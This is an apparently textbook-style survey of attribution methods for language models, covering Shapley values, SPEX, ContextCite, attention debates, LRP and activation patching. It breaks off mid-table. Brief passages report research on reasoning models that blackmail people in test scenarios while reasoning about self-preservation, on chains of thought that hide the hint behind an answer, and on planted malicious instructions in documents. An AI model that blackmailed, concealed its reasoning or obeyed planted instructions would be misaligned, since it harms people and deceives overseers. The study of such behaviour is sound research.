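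Two words might determine an output that is 1 when the model gives its answer and 0 when it doesn't. Either word could be enough for the answer, or both could be necessary.

| | Either word suffices | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

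When either word is enough, the first word added raises the output by 1 and the second has no effect. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. When both words are needed, the second word added raises the output by 1, and each word again gets 0.5. The Shapley values alone therefore can't show whether one word is enough or both are needed. Any method whose scores add up to the total change, and which gives interchangeable words equal scores, must give 0.5 in both cases.

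Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, but its scores are hard to interpret. Two scores of 0 suggest that neither word mattered, and two scores of 1 add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1.

LIME's scores depend on its proximity weights. If all four versions of the prompt have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5 in both cases. If the weights fall off so fast that the version with neither word has almost no weight, the fit approaches the leave-one-out scores of 0 and 1. So two people can run LIME on the same prompt with different values of $\sigma$ and reach opposite conclusions about whether the words mattered.

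Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the $n$ units, which takes $2^n$ runs. The 13 words of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" require 8,192 runs, and 100 words would require about $10^{30}$. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of approximations. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear model much as LIME does, but weights the subsets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every subset. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), whose software library *Interpreto* includes LIME and KernelSHAP, say such explanations typically take 10 to 100 runs. On the 13-word prompt, 100 runs would cover about 1% of the subsets.

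### Scoring interactions

The missing information is how much a pair of words adds beyond what each adds alone:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This interaction score is $-1$ when either word suffices and $+1$ when both are needed for the answer. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) interpret a negative interaction as redundancy and a positive one as synergy. That interpretation assumes each word raises the output by itself. If both words lower it, a negative interaction means they reinforce each other.

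Kang and colleagues use the film review phrase "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is a word of praise. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, because the praise comes from the combination of the two words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking example in which a name in the claim matters because it also occurs in the evidence. A score for either mention alone doesn't show this match.

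The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 100 words there are 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods enumerated every group up to a chosen size and could handle only about 20 units. SPEX instead writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

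This is a Fourier transform for functions of present and absent words. The term for a group changes sign whenever one of its words is added to or removed from the prompt. In both small cases the coefficient for each single word is $-\tfrac14$, so single-word scores can't distinguish the two cases. The coefficient for the pair is $-\tfrac14$ when either word suffices and $+\tfrac14$ when both are required.

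There are still $2^n$ coefficients, but Kang and colleagues observe that nearly all of them are close to zero in practice. SPEX chooses masked prompts whose results give sums over large batches of coefficients, and many of these batches contain only one large coefficient. Repeating the measurement with shifted masks changes that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the words it belongs to. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. On inputs too long for the earlier interaction methods, SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked prompts up to 20% more accurately than methods that score units separately.

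Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini got this puzzle wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two mentions of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two mentions and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may be overfitted to the standard version of the problem.

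The main obstacle is the number of times the model must be run, which for SPEX is about 20,000 with 100 units and groups of up to five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In two tasks, dropping one word from a group with one of the largest coefficients gave another such group more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masked prompts, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the results, and reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy.

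That regularity can fail. In a pure double negative, masking either word flips the sentiment and masking both restores it. The pair then has a large coefficient while the single words have coefficients of exactly zero, so a tree that grows by picking the most useful word first has nothing to start from. (The Shapley value of both words is zero as well.)

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15 to 25% better than the lasso, which fits one weight per unit, and its lead grew with more runs while the lasso levelled off. Butler and colleagues also note that SHAP did worse on this test than always predicting the average output. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because Shapley values divide up the difference in output between the full and the empty prompt and were not designed to predict the output on a random half of the words.

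### What to put in place of a missing word

All these methods need the model's output on a prompt with something missing, but a language model has no input that means "missing". Deleting the second "John" from the shop prompt leaves "When John and Mary went to the shops, gave the bag to", a kind of sentence that is rare in training text. If the preference for "Mary" then falls sharply, the cause may be the missing clue or the broken grammar. Deletion also moves every later word one position earlier. The problem is worse for LIME and SHAP, which often remove half the words or more, so much of their evidence comes from unnatural fragments.

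Researchers have several alternatives to plain deletion:

| Substitute | The second clause becomes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Padding or mask token | "[MASK] gave the bag to" | "John" against a filler |
| Plausible rewording | "He gave the bag to", "Peter gave the bag to" | "John" against other likely words |
| Minimal counterfactual | "Mary gave the bag to" | "John" against one chosen alternative |

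A filler keeps the other words in place, but it can affect the prediction itself. Padding tokens bring short texts up to a common length, and programs normally make the model ignore them. Models such as DistilBERT were trained to fill in mask tokens, but Llama was trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. Kang and colleagues used mask tokens with both. The choice of filler can also change how methods compare, as it did in the tests of Jacobian Scopes.

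Plausible rewording keeps the text natural but may preserve the information the original word carried. If "he" replaces the second "John", it still refers to John, so the replacement would probably preserve much of the preference for "Mary" and make the second "John" look unimportant. The score also depends on which replacements are likely, and so on the model or person proposing them.

The minimal counterfactual avoids both problems. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives an equally natural sentence and reverses the model's preference. But the result holds only for that contrast. Changing it to "Peter" would leave neither of the first two names repeated, so the comparison would measure the effect of removing the clue rather than reversing it. Someone also has to think of the alternative, which is easy for a template with two names but hard for a legal contract.

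Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much unnatural edits matter in a related setting, the long chain of thought that reasoning models write before answering. In scenarios where the model could threaten to expose someone's private information, they inserted sentences into the chain of thought that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar ideas. Some sentences were handwritten or copied from other chains of thought, and others came from repeatedly sampling the model itself at that point. The handwritten and copied sentences barely changed the final decision on average. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they stopped the threats completely.

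In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. The experiment tested insertion rather than deletion, and the resampled sentences may have made a more relevant argument in their context. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small effect as proof that the content doesn't matter.

### Long documents and ContextCite

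Deleting a whole sentence from a long article usually leaves readable text, so unnatural inputs are less of a problem with larger units. The main concern becomes the number of model runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for answers that a model writes from documents in its prompt. The method aims to find the sources that caused a statement, which may differ from the sources that support it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no source supports it.

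ContextCite's procedure resembles LIME without the proximity weights. It splits the documents into sentences and draws random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each subset, it computes the probability $p$ that the model would produce the original statement and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear model better because it is unbounded. It then uses the lasso to fit one weight per sentence, which is that sentence's score.

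In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random subsets were enough. An ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more unknown weights than measurements. The lasso can find one because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most weights should be zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same reason for applying this fit to individual tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three summarisation and question-answering datasets. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. The other removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed scores ranked the results correctly. Using only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norm, attention weights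 and similarity in meaning. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

These tests somewhat favour ContextCite, because it learns from random removals and the second test scores it on more of them, while gradient and attention methods don't use removals. A test with planted causes is more independent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

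The linear model again has trouble when either of two inputs is enough. Suppose an article gives the same date in two places. A linear fit divides the credit between them and predicts a drop if either is removed, though removing just one would change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example in which the effects of two sentences do add up. But the lasso did worse in the ProxySPEX tests, which included question answering over several Wikipedia articles, and this suggests that effects often don't add up. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, which is not quite right, because leave-one-out would give both copies of the date a score of zero instead of dividing the credit.

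*AttriBoT* approximates leave-one-out with less computation by using a smaller model as a stand-in and by testing large blocks of text before the sentences inside them. However, smaller stand-ins gave scores that were less faithful to the original model's. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shapley-based methods perform poorly or require too much computation on long contexts, and adds an informed search that narrows down the text instead of scoring all of it.

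### From one token to a whole answer

An answer of 200 tokens is 200 predictions, each with its own explanation. As Poché and colleagues note, the scores form a matrix with a row for each input unit and a column for each output token. The log-probability of an answer $r_1, \dots, r_m$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over these predictions:

$$\log p(r_1, \dots, r_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(r_k \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

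Adding up the columns can miss part of an input's influence on the answer, because each prediction also depends on the tokens the model has already written. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932, so it was built before the war." When a program deletes the document's sentence and rescores the second half of the answer, the date is still in the first half. The document therefore gets a low score for "before the war", although without it the model might never have mentioned a date.

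When ContextCite explains a selected statement, it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. Its score therefore measures a kind of direct effect, leaving out influence that passes through text the model has already written. To include that influence, a researcher has to let the model write a new answer after the input changes, then decide whether the two answers say the same thing. Keeping the wording fixed avoids this comparison, but a change that only makes the model phrase the same fact differently still lowers the probability of the original words.

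### Finding the sentences that matter in a reasoning trace

The problem is most severe for reasoning models, whose answers follow thousands of tokens of their own text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences in these reasoning traces that most influence the final answer. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

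An older approach interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence and compared the answers before and after it. This method ranked calculations as the most important sentences. But a calculation may already be determined once the model has decided what to calculate, and the sentence containing that decision doesn't yet change the answer if the model has to answer immediately.

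Their alternative lets the model finish. For a sentence $s_i$, they generate 100 continuations that include it and 100 that start just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence $t_i$. Often $t_i$ merely paraphrases $s_i$, so they keep only the cases where the two differ enough in meaning according to a separate language model. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

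$$\text{importance}(s_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid t_i \not\approx s_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer with a different sentence in its place. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step mattered more than sentences that calculate or recall facts.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, giving 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Making the model answer right after this sentence did not reveal its importance, because the conversion had not yet produced a result.

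The method takes a lot of compute because, at 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace needs over 14,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, scored tokens with integrated gradients instead and reported that only a small part of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. Their method takes much less compute, but it explains the answer with the finished trace held fixed, so it can overlook a sentence that affected the answer by changing what the model wrote next.

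Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed, which is meant to estimate the direct effect. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and measures the total effect, but correlations this low provide only weak support for either method.

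After a sentence is replaced, the model may state the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the whole trace. They call the number of interventions this takes the sentence's resilience. In traces that ended in blackmail, every type of sentence looked about equally important when replaced only once. When they kept only traces where the idea never returned, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. However, if an idea nearly always comes back, the few traces without it may be unusual in other ways too, which could partly explain their different endings.

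The same team studied how an input affects a model's answer through the reasoning the model writes. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 reasoning traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, placed the first few sentences of each trace after the question and let the model continue, repeating this with longer and longer portions. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual rather than concentrated in one sentence. Deleting the hint while keeping the finished trace would therefore understate the hint's influence, because the trace already contains part of it.

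## Evidence from splitting the output into contributions

Every block in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can use a single run of the model to calculate how much each block raised or lowered a logit, without masking any words or altering any activations.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes the sum that makes up a logit and reads off each component's term. To compare "Mary" with "John", let $u$ be the "Mary" column of the unembedding matrix minus the "John" column. Ferrando and colleagues give formulas for parts of different sizes:

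| Part of the network | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Attention head | $a^{l,h}_n \cdot u$ |
| MLP block | $m^l_n \cdot u$ |
| Single neuron | $z_k\,(w_k \cdot u)$ |
| One source position, through one head | $a_{nj}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u$ |

In the first two rows, the contribution is the dot product of $u$ with the vector that the head or block adds at the last position. In the third row, $z_k$ is the neuron's activation and $w_k$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream per unit of activation. The last row divides a head's contribution among the positions it attends to, using the attention weight $a_{nj}$.

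Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 and splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.1}_{\text{embedding}} + \underbrace{2.2}_{\text{head A}} - \underbrace{0.8}_{\text{head B}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{MLP blocks}} = 3.0$$

Head A contributes 2.2 towards "Mary" and head B contributes 0.8 towards "John". Head A's contribution is 73% of the total of 3.0, but this percentage can't be read as a share of the prediction, because the positive terms alone add up to 3.8. The 1.5 from the MLP blocks could also be the sum of large opposing terms, such as 20 from some neurons and −18.5 from others.

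Splitting head A's 2.2 by source position might show that 2.0 came from the position of "Mary". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this finer split to compare how much two groups of prompt tokens contribute to the next token's logit. But in the upper layers, the stream at a position also contains information from other words, so a contribution from the position of "Mary" may not come from the word itself.

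Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects. It does not attribute any of the name movers' output to the four heads that steer GPT-2 small's name movers away from "John", because that influence appears in the name movers' own terms. Measuring indirect and total effects requires changing activations and recomputing the later layers.

The terms also add up only in logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that the softmax is strongly non-linear, so a sum of logit contributions can't be treated as a sum of probability contributions. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible tokens, a first contribution of 1.5 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 82%, but a second contribution of 1.5 would raise it only from 82% to 95%. *IG-Lens* applies integrated gradients from layer to layer to obtain contributions that add up to the probability.

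### The normalisation step

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor in the final normalisation at its value from the original run, although removing a component would change it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error. They subtracted each head's output $c$ from the final stream $r$, normalised again and compared the logits:

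$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r - c)\,W_U$$

Here LN is the final normalisation and DE is the true direct effect. For the correct next token in 1,000 passages, direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small differed from DE by 49% of DE's average size.

This error may be much smaller for logit differences. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 18 and "John" 15, and a head adds 0.5 to "Mary" alone. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by 1%, the remaining logits grow to 17.68 and 15.15. The head's true effect on the "Mary" logit is then 0.32 instead of 0.5, because the rescaling acts on the whole logit. Its effect on the difference is 0.47, which is close to the estimated 0.5.

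*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year, similarly compared three neurons' unnormalised scores with their direct effects, measured by patching. The results differed only in magnitude.

Some neurons act mainly through the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", whose output has little direct effect on any logit but changes the size of the stream. Holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect that some of these neurons had on the model's loss, but did not significantly change the effect of randomly chosen neurons. A larger divisor pulls all the logits closer together, so an entropy neuron can make the model less confident in "Mary" even though its direct attribution is small.

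Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation layer with a linear operation, so that direct logit attribution gave the exact direct effect. The models predicted text almost as well as before. However, they only approximate the original models, so an exact account of one of their predictions may not be exact for GPT-2.

### The dispute over attention weights

Direct logit attribution identifies components, but users often want to know which words mattered. Attention weights seem to show this, since the model already computes a weight for each position.

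In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

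Neither held consistently. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and agreement between attention and leave-one-out deletion ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

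For the second test, Jain and Wallace either shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same score, 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

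Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. The shuffled weights therefore did not come from any model that had learned to attend that way. They also rejected the assumption that an explanation has to be the only possible one.

In their own experiment, they trained a complete second model, the adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that training rewarded the adversary for matching the original model's predictions on each example while making its attention as different as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial attention performed less reliably than the learned attention, so the case against attention was unproven.

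*Staying True to Your Word* argues that training the adversary in this experiment to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and hence similar attention. A failure to find very different weights could therefore be due to the training objective. Results also varied by task in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), where the procedure produced adversaries with different attention for classification but not for question answering or sentence inference.

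Jain and Wallace's results suggest that attention did badly because the BiLSTM mixes information between words. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention. In the BiLSTM, the vector at "was" already contains information about "waste", so attending to either position can give the same answer. The problem should be worse in transformers, which mix information between positions in every layer and have many heads.

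*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. It compared attention when a model obeyed and when it failed, on prompts where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest. The average weight on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages over heads could hide a difference in one important head, but a heat map of average attention would not have shown why the model failed.

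Attention weights are best understood as accurate descriptions of one step, in that they show which positions a head draws information from. Jain and Wallace's results don't change that. However, it is a mistake to treat the weights as scores for how much the words at those positions influenced the final output.

### Repairing attention scores

An attention weight omits the size of the vector it multiplies. A head might give one position a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. If the vectors it would copy from them have lengths 0.1 and 2, the first adds a vector of length 0.08 and the second adds one of length 0.4. The usual correction therefore takes the norm of the whole term:

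$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

Scoring each vector by its length still ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they cancel. Ferrando and colleagues describe an alternative that scores each vector by how close it is to the head's combined output.

Both corrections concern a single layer. To trace information back to the input words, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the information that stays in the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

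$$\hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^l + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

Suppose "to" has a combined weight of 0.3 on the second "John" in layer 2, and that position has a combined weight of 0.2 on "Mary" in layer 1. Rollout multiplies these weights, giving "Mary" a contribution of 0.06 along this path. But the layer-2 head may copy only a part of the vector that has nothing to do with "Mary", in which case the true contribution is zero. Rollout does not account for which part of the vector a head copies. It also ignores the MLP blocks, and because its weights are never negative, it cannot show a path lowering a prediction's score.

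DecompX, a 2023 method by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, carries the content along as well. It represents the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

At the start, each position has only its own token's part. An attention head multiplies every part by the same matrix and attention weights it used in the original run, so the parts still add up. The non-linear function in an MLP block is harder to split, so DecompX scales each token's part by the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. If the input is 2.0 and the output is 1.9, it multiplies each part by 0.95. At the end, every input token has its own vector, and multiplying that vector by the output weights gives the token's signed contribution to the prediction.

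*DePass* (2025) splits the model's internal state into parts, carries them through the layers and the final language modelling step, and uses them for both attribution and decoding.

A fuller decomposition doesn't always give a more useful ranking. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortened prompts by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens, and compared DecompX with GlobEnc, an earlier method that combines vector norms with rollout. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3 8B with the full prompt and with half the tokens.

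| Task | Full prompt | Half, chosen by GlobEnc | Half, chosen by DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.9% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Question answering | 81.3% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 78.6% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

DecompX did better only on reasoning. BERT, a small separate model, supplied all the scores, so the experiment tests which words are useful to keep rather than which words Llama-3 relied on.

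Like the norm-based scores, DecompX takes the attention weights as given, so a word that mainly determines where a head attends gets little credit for doing so. This is a serious omission on the Mary and John prompt, where the second "John" matters largely because it makes the name mover heads attend less to the first.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards. It starts with the value of the output, such as a logit of 3.0, and calls this the relevance. It then divides the relevance among the neurons of the layer below, and so on down to the input. At every layer $l$ the total should stay the same:

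$$\sum_i R^{l}_i = \sum_j R^{l+1}_j$$

In a linear layer, each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 3.0 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2.0 and 1.0. If they contributed 4 and −3, they receive 12 and −9, which still add up to 3.0 but are much larger. The scores grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling, because their sum is the denominator. Programs usually prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost as a result. For a non-linear function that acts on one number at a time, the standard rule passes the relevance back unchanged.

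*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to transformers but stopped at the attention heads, because it aimed to rank heads rather than words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that other early versions used LRP rules only inside attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through MLP blocks.

Attention needs a special rule because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the vectors it copies. Some earlier versions treated the weights as constants and passed all the relevance through the copied vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules that give both a share:

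- **Products.** The attention weight and the copied value each receive half the relevance of their product. Giving the full amount to both would count it twice.
- **Softmax.** Relevance on the attention weights passes back to the scores that the softmax converted into those weights. If $q_j$ is the score for position $j$, $a_j$ its weight and $R'_j$ the relevance on that weight, the score receives $q_j\,(R'_j - a_j \sum_k R'_k)$.
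- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant.

The first two rules let a word receive credit for directing attention, as the second "John" does. But the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. If two positions have equal attention scores, a relevance of 1 on the first weight gives the scores relevances that add up to 0 instead of 1.

The equal split of products is also partly a convention, because the order of multiplication can change the relevance scores without changing the output. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers. If it multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the rule gives the third number half the relevance and the others a quarter each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first number gets half instead.

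*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to compute these scores. The method multiplies the input by a gradient, but changes how the gradient passes through the non-linear, attention and normalisation steps, so it needs only one backward pass. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP library LXT, says the calculation also produces a relevance score for every neuron as a by-product.

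Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision models, and reported that its explanations were more faithful than those of other methods. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to find which parts of a prompt shaped the algorithms a language model wrote, and *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to look for neurons tied to particular languages. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that software already builds for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to rewrite it for each architecture.

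These applications show that LRP is practical, but few of them test whether its scores are right. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared LRP with integrated gradients, gradient times input, rollout and random scores, on models of cell biology that include versions of Gemma 2 and Pythia. The best combination of rules differed by architecture, and included the AttnLRP rule for the Pythia model but not for the Gemma 2 model. In another model, replacing the AttnLRP rule with an older attention rule left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. The researchers chose the rules with the same evaluation they used to compare methods, so a user with a new model can't assume that a published set of rules will work best.

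*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that these methods also lack a way to assign relevance to position. On the Mary and John prompt, the position of the first "John" affects the name movers more than the identity of the name does, and a method that scores only word embeddings cannot attribute that effect to position.

In practice, the scores also do not always sum to the target logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which introduces a related method for scoring components, measured the gap between the sum of each method's scores and the target logit. The average normalised error was 0.73 for the new method, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for plain gradients. The paper also acknowledges that its method misses heads that suppress the predicted name, such as 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small. Direct logit attribution shows these heads as negative terms.

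### How many components share a prediction

Splitting an output always produces a list of contributions, but the list may be long. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) counted the contributors to one prediction in several models with 125 million parameters. Given the prompt "The cat is much bigger", the models predicted "than". In a conventional transformer, direct logit attribution spread the prediction over about 1,200 effective contributors, counting neurons and attention heads.

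Oskin also trained models whose parts are easier to read. Each unit in their MLP blocks computes two values between 0 and 1, each indicating whether a pattern is present, and combines them as "A and B" or "A and not B". Training pushes these values towards 0 or 1. In such a model, the same prediction had about 31 effective contributors. Penalizing units for being active together reduced this to about 15, and the model predicted text about as well as before.

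The explanation then involved only three components. A unit that responds to words such as "longer" and "more" added 2.9 to the logit of "than", an attention head attending to "bigger" added another 2.9, and a unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker" added 1.9. The same three components supported "than" in every comparative prompt Oskin tried.

The contrast is striking, but it comes from one training run per model and one favourable kind of prediction. When the legible model predicted "not", or "be" after "They will never", the contributions still spread over hundreds of components. The paper gives no formula for the effective number. A common definition squares each contributor's share of the total size of all contributions, adds the squares and takes the reciprocal. If Oskin used that definition, no contributor in the conventional model could have accounted for more than about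 3% of the total.

When contributions are spread this widely, there may be no single component responsible for the prediction. A researcher can still rank the neurons and name the top five, and the labels for those neurons may well make sense. Oskin found that some neurons in the conventional model also responded to comparatives such as "more" and "larger". But the top five could leave out most of the computation, so a report of the top components should also state how much of the output they account for and show positive and negative terms separately.

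How localised a prediction looks also depends on the size of the parts. One MLP block's large contribution may be the sum of thousands of small neuron contributions, so a prediction can look localised when split by block but diffuse when split by neuron. Grouping activations into learned features, as attribution graphs do, may shorten the list of contributors again.

Testing components one at a time can also miss a contribution they share, as with the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. In one of Oskin's legible models, removing any single "A and B" unit typically had almost no effect on the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, roughly halving the probability the model gave the correct token on average.

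## Evidence from replacing internal activations

A head's contribution to the logit difference shows what the head added on one run, but not what the model would have predicted if the head's output had been different. Researchers can find out by overwriting that output during a run and letting the later layers use the new value. In activation patching, the new value usually comes from a run on a different prompt.

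### Three runs and a recovery score

Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the counterfactual prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". A common procedure takes three runs:

1. The clean run processes the original prompt, and the program saves the activations.
2. The corrupted run processes the counterfactual prompt, and the program records the output.
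3. The patched run processes the counterfactual prompt again, but the program replaces one component's activation with the value it saved from the clean run.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that every saved activation has a matching position. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 60% of the gap:

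$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Components that reduce the preference for "Mary" get negative scores. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because two heads that pass the same information along a chain could each recover 0.6.

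Some researchers use a different denominator, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers by human preference, divides a patch's effect by the original preference alone, so a score of 1 means the preference has vanished. In the example, a patch that lowered the clean logit difference from 3 to 0 would score 1.0 on that scale but account for only 0.6 of the gap between the two prompts.

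### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model predict a country, since both prompts call for one.

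They list several ways to change the names in a Mary and John sentence. Applied to the prompt above, whose names run Mary, John, John, they give the following tests:

| New sequence of names | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
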